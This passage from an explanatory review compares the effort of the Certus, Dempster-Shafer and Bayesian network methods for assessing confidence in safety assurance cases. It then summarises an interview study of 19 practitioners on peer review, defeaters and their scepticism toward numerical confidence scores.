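|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, worst case | 10,141 | 971 | 1,716 |
| Decisions, average case | 390 | 480 | 735 |
| Hours, worst case | 270 | 18 | 34 |
| Hours, average case | 13 | 14 | 26 |

The worst case for Certus is so high because an engineer would write a separate line for every combination of levels, and two sub-claims with nine levels each have 81 combinations. In the average case, engineers write their own rule for only one step in five and use ready-made rules or default values for the rest.

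The hours are rough estimates because Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, allowing five minutes for each judgment about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a rule. Judging the 132 pieces of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long mainly because it requires two judgments per piece of evidence, each counted as five minutes. If the second judgment took only a few seconds, most of the difference would disappear. Diemert works for a company that sells assurance-case software.

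The study covers only the initial assessment. A new indicator value requires no further decisions because the rules are already in place, but a software update may require many, and nobody has measured how much effort those decisions take.

### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, most often for cars, aircraft or defense. All 19 relied on reviews by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had applied a numerical method to a real system.

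Thirteen participants viewed numerical methods negatively. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people trust numbers elsewhere in engineering. One participant expected a regulator who heard "86% confidence" to ask for proof, which would require mathematics that is hard to defend. Others doubted that experts could turn their judgment into reliable inputs.

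Eleven of the thirteen critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Nine participants worried about subjectivity in both verbal and numerical assessments, and people who used defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case) did not know when to stop looking for more. But one company that had already written a safety case for each release found about 25 new problems when it began to search for defeaters, and about twelve were hard to fix.

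Only six of the 19 had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or others. The practitioner who favored numbers used a Bayesian method in which experts correct a starting value they are given, even an arbitrary one. Experts found this easier than producing a number from scratch.
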